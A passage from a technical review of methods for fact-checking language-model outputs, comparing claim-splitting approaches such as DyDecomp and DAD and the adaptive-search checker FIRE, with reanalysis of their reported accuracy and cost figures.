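Suppose E is 20% and eᵣ is 5%. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 80% on the pieces gains 0.64 − 0.57, or 7 points. A strong verifier whose accuracy rises from 88% to 92% loses 10 points, because it has little to gain from easier questions. The formula is only a rough model, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the two sources of noise in E.

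They did test the role of complexity. When they added the preceding sentences to each WiCE claim, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%. Splitting now helped, but by 1 point at most. When they cut the FELM answers into short claims, splitting those claims further lowered balanced accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

A third experiment varied the length of the text and the number of claims. Hu and colleagues assembled 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and told GPT-4o how many claims to make from each. For single sentences, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and fell to 0.85 with nine claims. For five sentences, it was 0.75 without splitting, 0.86 with three or four claims, and 0.79 with nine. For nine sentences, it was 0.62 without splitting and peaked at 0.73 with six claims. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences.

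This is good evidence against splitting every text as finely as possible. It also suggests a rule based on sentence count, which takes little compute. A learned method such as DyDecomp, covered in the next section, ought to outperform that rule.

### Matching evidence to each claim

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* tests whether splitting fails because the pieces don't get the right evidence. It uses PHEMEPlus, a collection of rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news, with news articles as evidence. The researchers split 399 complex rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the relevant passages and gave a verdict for each sub-claim. Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, then judged the original claims, except those labelled unverified, using different combinations of this material.

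| Material given with the claim | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, no sub-claims | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Giving each sub-claim its own evidence raised the score by 0.0625, the gain the paper emphasises, but only when the model was also given the correct verdict on every sub-claim. Without those verdicts, the score was lower than with no splitting. Repeating all the evidence for each sub-claim gained only 0.023 even with the correct verdicts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

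A real checker has to predict the verdicts. When Qwen3-14B did so on a smaller test set, the final macro-F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Errors in the verdicts therefore lowered the final score much less when each sub-claim had its own passages, though people had still chosen those passages.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* also argues that a verifier that abstains does less harm than one that guesses wrongly, but the support for this is thin. With matched evidence, a graph neural network that abstained on 35% of sub-claims led to a final score of 0.584, slightly below the 0.596 for Qwen, which abstained on 16%. The network's score had a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs.

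The other two datasets in the paper had no human-selected passages or sub-claim verdicts, so the model received all the evidence repeated for each sub-claim. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, macro-F1 fell by 0.067, from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, it fell by 0.011, which is within the noise.

These losses may overstate the harm of splitting claims in an ordinary pipeline. The model received every sub-claim and every copy of the evidence in one prompt, and the researchers cut off prompts longer than 40,960 tokens. A pipeline like FActScore avoids this problem because it checks each claim in a separate prompt.

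### Sub-questions and reasoning drift

Some checkers split a claim into questions. Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Think Right, Not More* on QuanTemp, a set of real-world numerical claims whose verdicts are true, false or conflicting. Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten separate chains of reasoning for each claim, and a smaller trained model picked the best. Adding yes/no sub-questions lowered macro-F1 from 53.2 to 51.8. When a majority vote replaced the trained model, adding sub-questions raised the score only from 46.2 to 46.4.

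The loss came mostly from claims with conflicting evidence, where F1 fell from 40.3 to 35.2. F1 on false claims rose by about a point.

Chungkham and colleagues blame reasoning drift, in which a model abandons a correct line of reasoning because it misreads the evidence or pursues a side issue. In one example, the claim was that Kenyans abroad had sent home over 400 billion shillings. One source confirmed this figure and another gave the equivalent in dollars, but the model treated the two amounts as conflicting. Sub-questions about minor details could plausibly cause more such mistakes. The researchers found drift in about 34% of 100 sampled claims, but that figure covers numerical claims in general, so it does not measure how much drift the sub-questions added.

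Using sub-questions to estimate difficulty worked better. A training claim was labelled simple if the model could judge it correctly without sub-questions, and the model's internal states were then used to sort new claims. Simple claims got one line of reasoning and the others got ten. The main benefit was speed. This method ran 1.8 times as fast as giving every claim ten lines, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 53.2 to 53.9.

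### One false part among true ones

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) reports the strongest results in favour of splitting. Its splitter checks its own output for compound claims, missing names or numbers, and repetition, then fixes any problems it finds. The researchers tested it on five datasets with a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as the verifier. Splitting claims raised accuracy over judging them whole by 0.2 points on FEVER, 1.1 on PubHealth, 2.1 on CovidFact, 15.9 on LIAR-PLUS and 25.8 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

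In one SciFact example, the claim is that the gene variant APOE4 increases the production of one protein, alters another, and causes certain neurons to degenerate. The evidence supports the first two parts but contradicts the third. The verifier accepted the whole claim, apparently because the support for the first two parts outweighed the contradiction. When it checked the three parts separately, it rejected the third.

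Tran and colleagues describe two different rules for combining the verdicts on the parts. They write in their account of the set-up that the majority verdict wins, but in their discussion of SciFact that one refuted part refutes the whole claim. Under the majority rule, the checker would still accept the false claim, because it accepted two parts and rejected only one. Splitting exposes the false claim in this example only under the second rule, and the paper doesn't make clear which rule produced the accuracy figures.

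The second rule also favours the more common label in SciFact. Of the 188 claims, 124 are false, so rejecting every claim would be 66% accurate. The verifier's accuracy was 54.1% on whole claims and 79.9% with splitting. Because 79.9% is well above 66%, a bias towards rejection cannot explain the entire gain, but it may explain part of it.

False parts hidden in compound claims may not explain the rest of the gain. Tran and colleagues report that 12% of the SciFact claims join two or more assertions with conjunctions, so splitting these claims could have added at most 12 points. The remaining gain must come from claims that are compound in other ways, from simpler wording, or from the combination rule. To separate these explanations, the researchers could adjust the verifier's threshold for unsplit claims so that it rejects as many claims without splitting as it did with splitting.

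The quality of the split also affects accuracy. With the same verifier, using FActScore's prompt to split claims raised accuracy on SciFact to 75.4% but lowered it by 8.9 points on FEVER and 19.7 points on CovidFact.

Users don't always want a claim rejected because one part is false. One rumour in *The Alignment Bottleneck* said that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France. News reports gave 144 passengers and six crew, so the annotators marked the number as false. The label for the whole claim is still "true" because the crash mattered more than the exact count. A rule that requires every part to be true would reject the claim, which could mislead someone who only wants to know whether a plane crashed.

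### When facts become derived figures

A false fact can become harder to recognise as a text develops. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in a chain of four AI agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors across 140 questions after the researcher's stage, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

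A GPT-4o judge without access to the filings caught 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the final report. The share caught by a program that compared the numbers with reference figures also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%.

In an example about Boeing, the planted error changes the cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, and the writer attributes it to supply chain disruption. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so costs actually fell by about 4%. The reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent.

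Part of the measured decline may come from errors that disappeared along the way. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report. Most disappeared at the writing stage. The share still present had fallen only from 96.8% at the start to 92.2% after the analyst's stage. Because so few had disappeared by then, the judge's 11.6-point drop at the analyst's stage is the best evidence that calculation itself makes errors harder to detect, although the two experiments used different models.

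Checking after each agent and passing corrections on reduced the share of errors that survived to 16.2%, compared with 58.4% when the same check ran only at the end. The comparison is unfair to the final check, because no agent remained to act on what it found. Still, a single check before the analyst's calculation caught 75.4% of the errors, nearly as many as all three checks together.

Splitting the finished report into claims does not recover the figures behind a calculation. For example, "Costs rose 8.3%" is already a single claim. To check it, a verifier needs the costs for both years, which the report may not give, and has to recalculate the percentage.

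### Four kinds of hard case

Lost context is the easiest of the hard cases to fix. A piece may lack the name, date, amount or attribution that made the original checkable. Tran and colleagues found that FActScore's prompt dropped "1,000" from a claim about 1,000 years, and turned what people said they thought into what they believed. A checker can restore the context or leave the claim whole. Adding context does not always help. When *MiniCheck* tested rewriting sentences to stand alone, GPT-4's average balanced accuracy stayed at 75.3%, probably because the supplied documents already made clear what the sentences were about. Context matters more when the checker has to search for evidence, because there are no supplied documents to clarify the claim.

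Relations between claims are harder to preserve. Tran and colleagues prompt the model to split "A because B" into A and B, which would lose the false causal claim in the earlier Canberra example. The repair prompt from Hu and colleagues includes a better example. In its corrected version of the French visa example, the claims about cancelled visas and deportations both keep Khan's criticism as the cause. These claims are no longer atomic, but the verifier can check the causal link.

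Derived quantities include totals, changes, ratios and converted units. The evidence often contains the inputs but not the result, as with the Germanwings passengers and crew or the Kenyan money in dollars. Splitting these claims more finely won't help, because the checker has to identify the inputs, find them and calculate the result. A fixed sequence of search and judgement may not include these steps.

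Missing evidence limits every method. In the PHEMEPlus data, annotators could not resolve 34% of the sub-claims from the available articles, all dated within two days of each event. Splitting can show which part of a claim lacks support, but a rule that requires every part to be resolved may leave far more claims unresolved. The rumours had about three sub-claims each, so if gaps in the evidence were independent, such a rule would leave about 71% of the rumours unresolved, compared with the 31% that the dataset labels unverified. Gaps about the same event probably cluster, which would lower the 71%. Some missing details, such as the exact number of passengers, may also not matter to the verdict.

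## DyDecomp: choosing how finely to split a claim

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the best way to split a text depended on its length and on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) argue that each verifier is most confident on claims of a particular size, so no single splitting prompt can suit them all. Their method, DyDecomp (dynamic decomposition), uses feedback from the verifier to learn when to split a claim.

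### Claim size and confidence

Lu and colleagues measure a claim's size by its atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts it contains. The table shows a simplified version of one of their examples, about a surfer.

| Atomicity | Facts | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Owen injured his head in 2015 and took a break, then came back in 2017 and has competed since |
| 1 | 2 | Owen injured his head in 2015 and took a break |
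| 0 | 1 | Owen came back in 2017 |

An atomicity of −1 means that a claim is partly trivial, such as "Owen exists".

The DyDecomp paper creates claims of different sizes by taking single facts that annotators had extracted from the FActScore biographies and repeatedly merging them in pairs, up to sixteen facts per claim. A merged claim is true only if all its facts are.

DyDecomp measures the verifier's confidence as |P(True) − P(False)|. A verifier that gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.2 has a confidence of 0.6. This measures how decisive the verifier is, whether or not it is right.

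With retrieved passages, confidence peaked at one fact for Llama 3 8B, at two for an older 7-billion-parameter Llama, and at four for a small T5 model trained on FActScore data. Without passages, the peak for Llama 3 8B moved to four facts, so the best size depends on the evidence as well as the model. The T5 model's confidence stayed between about 0.535 and 0.538 at every size, so its peak means little. The finding therefore depends on the two Llama models, whose confidence varied by tenths.

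### How DyDecomp decides

DyDecomp starts with the whole claim and repeats these steps:

1. A small network, the policy, reads the current state and chooses to split the next piece or keep it. The state is a list of 768 numbers that summarises the pieces so far.
2. If the policy chooses to split, a large language model divides the piece into two parts of roughly equal length and content.
3. A second small network updates the state from the text of the new pieces and an estimate of how much information each lost in the split.

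The process handles larger pieces first and ends when the policy keeps every piece as it is. The verifier then judges each piece, and the claim passes only if every piece passes.

During training, the verifier also scores each split, and the policy receives a reward:

reward = average confidence in the two parts − confidence in the unsplit piece.

If the verifier's confidence is 0.4 on a claim and 0.8 and 0.6 on its two parts, the reward is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Training uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that makes choices with better-than-expected rewards more likely while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

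The trained part has only 4.73 million parameters, and training took about 80 GPU hours. The verifier and the splitting model (Llama 3 70B in the main test) stay unchanged. But every split requires a separate call to the splitting model, so dividing a claim into four pieces takes three calls, while a fixed prompt takes one.

One of the test passages has two sentences about the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini, one on her interests after retirement and one on her foundation. FActScore's prompt produced eight claims from it, and another fixed prompt produced eleven. DyDecomp, trained for Llama 3 8B without evidence, produced two, one for each sentence. Splitting the passage between its sentences would have given the same result. Lu and colleagues did not compare DyDecomp's accuracy with that rule or with leaving claims unsplit, so their results do not show whether the learned policy improves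 on either.

### Gains in confidence and accuracy

The main test compared DyDecomp with four fixed splitting prompts, using Llama 3 8B as the verifier in three set-ups. The table gives DyDecomp's difference from the average of the four prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of claims | Verifier receives | Confidence, two facts | Accuracy, two facts | Confidence, four facts | Accuracy, four facts |
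|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI | retrieved passages | +0.08 | +0.25 | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| | example verdicts | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| | the claim only | +0.07 | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| ChatGPT | retrieved passages | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| | example verdicts | +0.10 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| | the claim only | +0.06 | −0.08 | +0.05 | −0.31 |

Confidence rose in every row, by 0.07 on average. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on the PerplexityAI claims but fell by about 0.11 on the ChatGPT claims, even though confidence rose slightly more on the ChatGPT claims. The paper's abstract also reports the 0.12 gain as an average across datasets, but that average leaves out the ChatGPT claims.

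A reward for confidence can easily produce this. Suppose the verifier correctly rejects the earlier false claim about Sydney and Melbourne with a confidence of 0.4. A split then drops the "because" and leaves two true claims, which the verifier accepts with a confidence of 0.9. The policy would receive the increase of 0.5 as its reward, even though the split turned a correct verdict into a missed hallucination.

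Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can over-optimise for confidence. They describe the accuracy gains on ChatGPT claims as negligible, but their own table includes losses. They blame the verifier, since these claims are more complex and cite no sources. They expect a stronger verifier to turn higher confidence into higher accuracy, but did not test one. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, strong verifiers gained least from splitting, so DyDecomp may help less with a strong verifier, even though its reward is most reliable there.

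The share of false claims in each set probably explains part of the difference. On the four-fact ChatGPT claims, six of the twelve accuracy scores for fixed prompts are exactly 0.835. On the four-fact PerplexityAI claims, five of the twelve are exactly 0.392. Different splits are unlikely to give identical scores unless the verifier gave every claim the same verdict. That verdict was probably "false", because rejecting one piece is enough to reject the whole claim. If so, about 84% of the ChatGPT claims and 39% of the PerplexityAI claims are false.

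DyDecomp splits a claim into fewer pieces, so the verifier has fewer chances to reject it. Accepting more claims raises accuracy where most are true and lowers it where most are false, even if the verifier is no better at telling true claims from false ones. On this reading, always answering "true" would be right on about 61% of the four-fact PerplexityAI claims. DyDecomp was right on 66% when the verifier was given retrieved passages, 46% when it was given example verdicts and 42% when it was given only the claim.

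Lu and colleagues justify the reward by a correlation of 0.88 between confidence and accuracy, measured across groups of claims of different sizes and sources for the two Llama verifiers. This correlation does not establish that a split which raises confidence in a particular claim makes the verdict more likely to be right. When they replaced the splitting model with DeepSeek-V3 and retested the PerplexityAI claims, the average accuracy gain shrank to about 0.05. With retrieved passages, DyDecomp's confidence was now lower than that of all four fixed prompts on both two-fact and four-fact claims, but its accuracy was still above their average.

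### Rewarding correct verdicts and good splits

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, train the splitting model itself. Their method, DAD, first trains Llama 3.1 8B on about 13,700 splits written by a 405-billion-parameter model. For each sentence, the trained model picks out what can be checked, makes it self-contained, notes relations such as cause or time, and then writes the claims, all in one call.

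In the second stage, the model writes eight alternative splits of each sentence, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward adds three equally weighted parts. One is for correct formatting. Another comes from a language model that judges the claims against a checklist, which asks, for example, whether each claim names its subject and keeps necessary qualifiers. The third depends on the verifier:

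verifier reward = 1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives to the claims being supported, and y is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't. If the verifier gives every part of a false sentence a probability of 0.9, this reward is only 0.19. DyDecomp's confidence measure would be 0.8 in the same case. DAD therefore penalises confident errors, but its training needs sentences with known labels.

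Magomere and colleagues reran DyDecomp as a baseline. The first four sets in the table contain Lu and colleagues' claims, and the last two contain whole answers.

| Test set | Items | Balanced accuracy, DAD / DyDecomp (%) | Reported F1, DAD / DyDecomp (%) | Claims per item, DAD / DyDecomp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI, two facts | 300 | 79.7 / 67.5 | 73.2 / 67.3 | 2.4 / 1.6 |
| PerplexityAI, four facts | 149 | 73.3 / 60.5 | 70.6 / 60.2 | 3.9 / 1.7 |
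| ChatGPT, two facts | 249 | 81.7 / 76.4 | 81.7 / 72.6 | 2.4 / 1.6 |
| ChatGPT, four facts | 115 | 81.6 / 77.4 | 78.6 / 59.2 | 4.3 / 1.6 |
| FELM | 184 | 56.4 / 55.3 | 67.2 / 68.6 | 5.2 / 1.7 |
| Bing Chat | 396 | 55.5 / 50.9 | 59.2 / 67.6 | 30.7 / 1.7 |

DAD has the higher balanced accuracy on all six sets, while DyDecomp has the higher F1 on the last two. The paper labels every F1 figure as macro-F1, which can't be right for Bing Chat. DyDecomp accepted 93.7% of the supported answers in that set and caught only 8.0% of the unsupported ones, which would limit its macro-F1 to about 56%. The reported figures fit the F1 for the "supported" label alone. Accepting every answer would score about 69% on that measure, higher than either method. The FELM figures appear to have the same problem. The reported averages of 71.75 for DAD and 65.91 for DyDecomp therefore mix two measures, so balanced accuracy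 is the safer comparison.

DyDecomp made about 1.7 claims per item for both short claims and long Bing Chat answers, so it hardly adapted to length. Magomere and colleagues suggest that its large pieces mix true and false statements, which makes a search less likely to find the passage that contradicts the false one. DyDecomp's best balanced accuracy, 77.4%, came on the four-fact ChatGPT claims, where Lu and colleagues had measured its largest losses in plain accuracy. This supports the explanation that those losses came partly from the share of false claims.

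The comparison does not isolate the splitting method, because the systems also used different verifiers and inputs. DyDecomp kept its original verifier, Llama 3 8B, and received whole answers, while DAD used the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and received one sentence at a time. A fairer test of DAD's training keeps the model and the verifier the same. In that test, DAD's macro-F1 averaged 76.0 on the four sets of merged claims, 4.4 points above its own prompt without training (71.6) but only 1.3 points above VeriScore's fixed prompt (74.7).

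DAD also had higher balanced accuracy than the untrained model on four of the six sets when used with ClearCheck-8B, a verifier it had not been trained for. Part of its benefit therefore comes from better claims in general, rather than from matching the claim size that works best for one verifier.

Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't guarantee good splits either. When the researchers removed the checklist and the initial training on examples, the model learned a claim size that suited the training set and made fewer claims. On the two-fact PerplexityAI set, the average number of claims fell from 2.0 to 1.5 while macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7. On FELM, which was not part of the training data, the average fell from 5.1 to 3.4 and the reported F1 fell from 68.6 to 64.9.

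Composite claims remained a problem for the full method. For example, DAD did not split a sentence saying that Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and received three high honours there. The verifier accepted the sentence, although the evidence described him as a fellow with three honours and did not mention attendance. Splitting the sentence would have isolated the unsupported part, but Magomere and colleagues consider the "not supported" label debatable.

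In another case, the verdict was wrong even though the split was good. A sentence said that the footballer Mauro Icardi was on loan from Paris Saint-Germain and the Argentina national team. DAD isolated the claim that he was on loan from the national team, which is impossible because national teams don't lend players. The verifier still accepted the claim, so a finer split could not have helped.

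*DecomposeRL* (2026) extends the idea by training a 7-billion-parameter model to generate questions about a claim. On test sets similar to its training data, the model averaged 86.3% balanced accuracy, within half a percentage point of a 32-billion-parameter baseline and a frontier model.

### Splitting only the difficult claims

A simpler approach is to decide once, at the start, whether to split a claim. *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims* (Chungkham, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this on the numerical claims in QuanTemp. The thesis used Llama 3.1 8B to judge each claim with or without yes/no sub-questions.

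| Method | F1, true | F1, false | F1, conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 41.2 | 66.7 | 30.6 | 46.2 |
| Split every claim | 31.7 | 64.8 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Split selected claims | 35.9 | 67.8 | 39.4 | 47.7 |

Splitting helped the model classify conflicting claims, which mix accurate and misleading parts, but made it worse at classifying true ones. One true claim was that Senator Rand Paul's 2011 budget included a big cut to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The model classified it correctly without sub-questions. With them, it also considered whether the cut had taken effect, which was not part of the claim, and changed its verdict to "conflicting". Chungkham attributed 24 of 40 sampled errors on true claims to this kind of overthinking, and another 12 to irrelevant evidence.

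Chungkham selected claims with an early version of the difficulty classifier that Chungkham and colleagues later used to choose how many lines of reasoning to generate. This version was trained on 1,500 examples, each labeled with the number of sub-questions the model needed to reach the correct verdict. Unlike DyDecomp's reward, these labels reflect whether splitting led to the right answer.

Selective splitting scored 1.5 points higher in macro-F1 than never splitting and 2.6 higher than always splitting. Three other versions of the classifier scored between 46.7 and 47.0, so the gain over never splitting was sometimes only half a point. Splitting only the claims whose true label was "conflicting" would have raised macro-F1 to 52.9, but in practice that label isn't available before the claim is checked.

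The benefit also depended on the model. For a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, selective splitting scored 53.7, compared with 52.3 for splitting everything and 51.3 for splitting nothing. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, splitting everything scored highest, at 46.4, compared with 44.2 for selective splitting and 39.1 for splitting nothing. Without sub-questions, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of only 3.2 on conflicting claims, so sub-questions may have helped mainly by prompting it to label claims as conflicting at all. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the three methods scored within a point of each other.

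## FIRE: searching only when the model is unsure

FIRE adapts the search and leaves the size of each claim unchanged. Xie and colleagues introduced it in November 2024 to avoid two inefficiencies of fixed pipelines. FacTool generates its queries before retrieving any results, and SAFE runs five searches even for a claim that its verifier could judge from memory. In *The cost of truth* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university where the team works, lead author Zhuohan Xie explains: "Many claims are simple enough that they don't require searches."

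### The loop

FIRE takes one atomic claim and starts with no evidence. It then repeats these steps:

1. A prompt gives the model the claim and the evidence so far. The model reasons in writing, then either answers true or false or writes one Google query.
2. If the model wrote a query, FIRE runs it and adds the returned snippets to the evidence.
3. The model receives the same prompt with the larger body of evidence and decides again.
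4. Once FIRE reaches a preset limit on searches, a different prompt removes the option to search and demands a verdict.

Xie and colleagues write the decision as f(c, E, k), where c is the claim, E is the evidence and k is the model's parametric knowledge. The function returns an answer if the model is confident and a search query if it isn't. The prompt tells the model to answer if it can do so confidently and to search if the evidence is insufficient. The published prompts contain no confidence threshold, although MBZUAI describes one. Users therefore can't raise a threshold for riskier claims, and they have no stated probability to correct against labelled examples. PCC, covered in the next section, uses measured confidence instead.

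The prompt is also ambiguous. It tells the model to judge whether the supplied "KNOWLEDGE" is sufficient, but that field is empty in the first round, so a model that followed the prompt literally would run a search for every claim. In practice, models also use what they learned in training, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered most of the BingCheck claims without searching. How often FIRE searches may therefore depend partly on how a model interprets the instruction.

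Early versions of FIRE often repeated the same query. Xie and colleagues added a rule that ends the loop when two consecutive queries or results are nearly identical, as measured by a small model that compares sentences by meaning. On Factcheck-Bench, which they used to choose FIRE's settings, the rule cut the search cost from $0.44 to $0.29 without reducing accuracy on false claims. Telling the model to vary its queries did not help.

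### An easy claim and an obscure one

Two claims from the earlier answer about Canberra show how the loop might run. For "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the model has no evidence in the first round but has learned the fact from its training data, so it answers "true" and FIRE stops after one model call and no searches.

For the claim "Griffin's design was entry number 29", the model may have learned that Griffin won the competition but not his entry number. It searches for Griffin's Canberra design, and the snippets confirm that he won but don't give the number. In the second round, it writes a narrower query about the numbered entries. If a snippet from an archive gives the number as 29, the model answers "true" in the third round, after two searches and three model calls. Each call includes the earlier snippets, so later rounds use more input tokens than the first.

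If no search finds the number, FIRE still has to answer true or false when it reaches the limit. It has no label for claims that the evidence can't settle. The forced verdict looks the same to a user as one that the model gave confidently in the first round.

The loop offers no protection when the model is confidently wrong. If the model is confident that Sydney and Melbourne became rivals because of Canberra, it accepts that claim in the first round without retrieving a passage that could correct it. A fixed pipeline would at least retrieve some evidence.

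### Where the savings come from

Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with three fixed checkers on 559 claims from three datasets. FacTool-QA has the 233 claims on which Chern and colleagues had tested FacTool. FELM-WK has 184 items that need world knowledge, and the researchers left these items unsplit to preserve context. The BingCheck sample has 142 claims. The table gives the total cost in dollars for each of two OpenAI models from 2024.

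| Checker | GPT-4o-mini: model | GPT-4o-mini: search | GPT-4o: model | GPT-4o: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 1.49 | 3.67 | 24.76 | 3.67 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 1.28 | not priced | 21.41 | not priced |
| SAFE | 0.43 | 2.93 | 6.34 | 2.93 |
| FIRE | 0.14 | 0.20 | 3.35 | 0.60 |

The headline figures, 7.6 times for model cost and 16.5 times for search cost, are averages from the GPT-4o-mini columns. FacTool's model cost was 10.6 times FIRE's, Factcheck-GPT's was 9.1 times and SAFE's was 3.1 times. FacTool's search cost was 18.4 times FIRE's and SAFE's was 14.7 times. Factcheck-GPT has no search price to compare because it collected web pages with its own tool.

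SAFE is the more relevant comparison because it was the cheapest and most accurate of the three overall. Compared with SAFE, FIRE cut the model cost by a factor of 3.1 and the search cost by a factor of 14.7 when using GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o, the factors were 1.9 and 4.9. In total, FIRE was about ten times cheaper than SAFE with GPT-4o-mini and 2.3 times cheaper with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE took 1.25 hours and SAFE took 4.25.

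The search costs also show how often FIRE searched. At the quoted price of $0.00105 per search, SAFE's $2.93 covers five searches per claim, as expected. FIRE made about one search per claim with GPT-4o and about one for every three claims with GPT-4o-mini. Most of the saving therefore came from claims that GPT-4o-mini judged without searching.

*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) cuts searches by storing the evidence its checker finds and reusing it for later claims about the same people or things, a method that doesn't depend on confidence. With GPT-5-mini, this reduced calls to search tools from 1,840 to 948 across five datasets, while macro-F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.06. The largest reduction was on BingCheck, from 159 calls to 38. Xie and colleagues had listed this kind of memory as future work. The two methods could be combined, so that a checker skips searches the model doesn't need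 and doesn't repeat ones it has already run.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

With GPT-4o, FIRE and SAFE were about equally accurate. Xie and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for each label on each dataset, which makes 18 measures. FIRE had the best result on 7 of these and SAFE on 6, but FIRE tied with SAFE on 4 of its 7. Based on the recall figures, FIRE misjudged about 116 claims and SAFE about 115.

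The choice of checker mattered more with GPT-4o-mini. The counts below also come from the rounded recall figures and could be off by one.

| Dataset | False / true claims | Missed hallucinations, SAFE / FIRE | False alarms, SAFE / FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 56 / 177 | 12 / 23 | 32 / 21 |
| FELM-WK | 85 / 99 | 48 / 48 | 24 / 18 |
| BingCheck | 42 / 100 | 13 / 14 | 19 / 9 |
| All | 183 / 376 | 73 / 85 | 75 / 48 |

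On FacTool-QA, FIRE's recall on false claims was 0.59, compared with 0.79 for SAFE. FIRE missed nearly twice as many hallucinations but raised fewer false alarms, so the two checkers had about the same accuracy, each judging about 189 claims correctly.

FIRE made fewer errors in total across the three datasets. SAFE caught about 12 more false claims but wrongly rejected about 27 more true ones. Ignoring cost, SAFE is therefore the better choice if a missed hallucination does more than about 2.25 times the harm of a false alarm. The cost difference was about $3 for all 559 claims, which is small if an error could harm someone but adds up over millions of claims.

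FELM-WK was hard for both checkers. The baseline scores that Xie and colleagues report for it don't match its mix of labels. Always answering "true" would give an F1 of 0.70 on the "true" label, where they report 0.84, and always answering "false" would give 0.63 on the "false" label, where they report 0.44. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE scored 0.71 on the "true" label and 0.53 on the "false" label, so it barely beat the first corrected baseline and did worse than the second.

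### More searches, or none

Xie and colleagues tried to curb GPT-4o-mini's overconfidence by telling it to search at least once or twice before answering. They tested this only on Factcheck-Bench.

| Instruction | Search cost ($) | Recall, false claims | Precision, false claims | F1, false claims | F1, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only if needed | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
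| At least one search | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| At least two searches | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

The FIRE paper concludes that the extra searches added cost and possibly noise without improving performance. That is right for F1, but requiring one search caught about 6 more of the 159 false claims and raised about 14 more false alarms among the 472 true ones. It cost only 41 cents more in total, so someone who mainly wants to catch hallucinations might reasonably require the search.

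The test of two searches is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini apparently ran fewer than two for many claims. The prompt requested both searches, but the program didn't enforce them. Two searches for each of the 631 claims would have cost at least $1.33 at the quoted price, but the bill was $0.87.

Removing search changed GPT-4o's scores little on two of the three datasets. On BingCheck, F1 on false claims was 0.71 without search and 0.68 with it, and F1 on true claims was 0.88 without search and 0.87 with it. On FELM-WK, the scores with and without search were within 0.02 of each other. But on FacTool-QA, recall on false claims fell from 0.71 to 0.54 without search, which means the model caught about 30 false claims instead of about 40. Xie and colleagues suggest that this dataset contains rarer facts.

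A third change affected the model's confidence without giving it any new information. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to output only its decision, without its reasoning, the search cost on the 559 claims rose from $0.20 to $0.59, while the cost of running the model halved because it wrote less. With GPT-4o, the search cost rose only from $0.60 to $0.68.

### Good judgement or easy claims?

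FIRE may save money because the model's confidence correctly indicates when a search is needed, or because most of the test claims need no search. The results give some support to both explanations.

GPT-4o-mini seems to have chosen its searches fairly well. It judged about 406 of the 559 claims correctly without search and 426 with about 190 searches, a gain of one correct verdict for roughly every ten searches. GPT-4o gained only about nine correct verdicts from some 570 searches, probably because it could already judge more of the claims correctly without searching.

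GPT-4o-mini made more errors than GPT-4o but searched only a third as often, so confidence did not track accuracy across these two models. On Factcheck-Bench, search costs imply that the same prompt led to about 0.7 searches per claim with GPT-4o-mini, 2.5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 with the small Llama 3.1 8B. How often FIRE searches therefore depends partly on the model, and replacing the model also changes FIRE's stopping rule.

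Written reasoning raises a similar doubt. It can help a model work out an answer, and on BingCheck, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, even though it searched less. On FELM-WK, however, it was slightly less accurate with written reasoning. Writing an argument for a verdict may make the model more confident whether or not the verdict is right.

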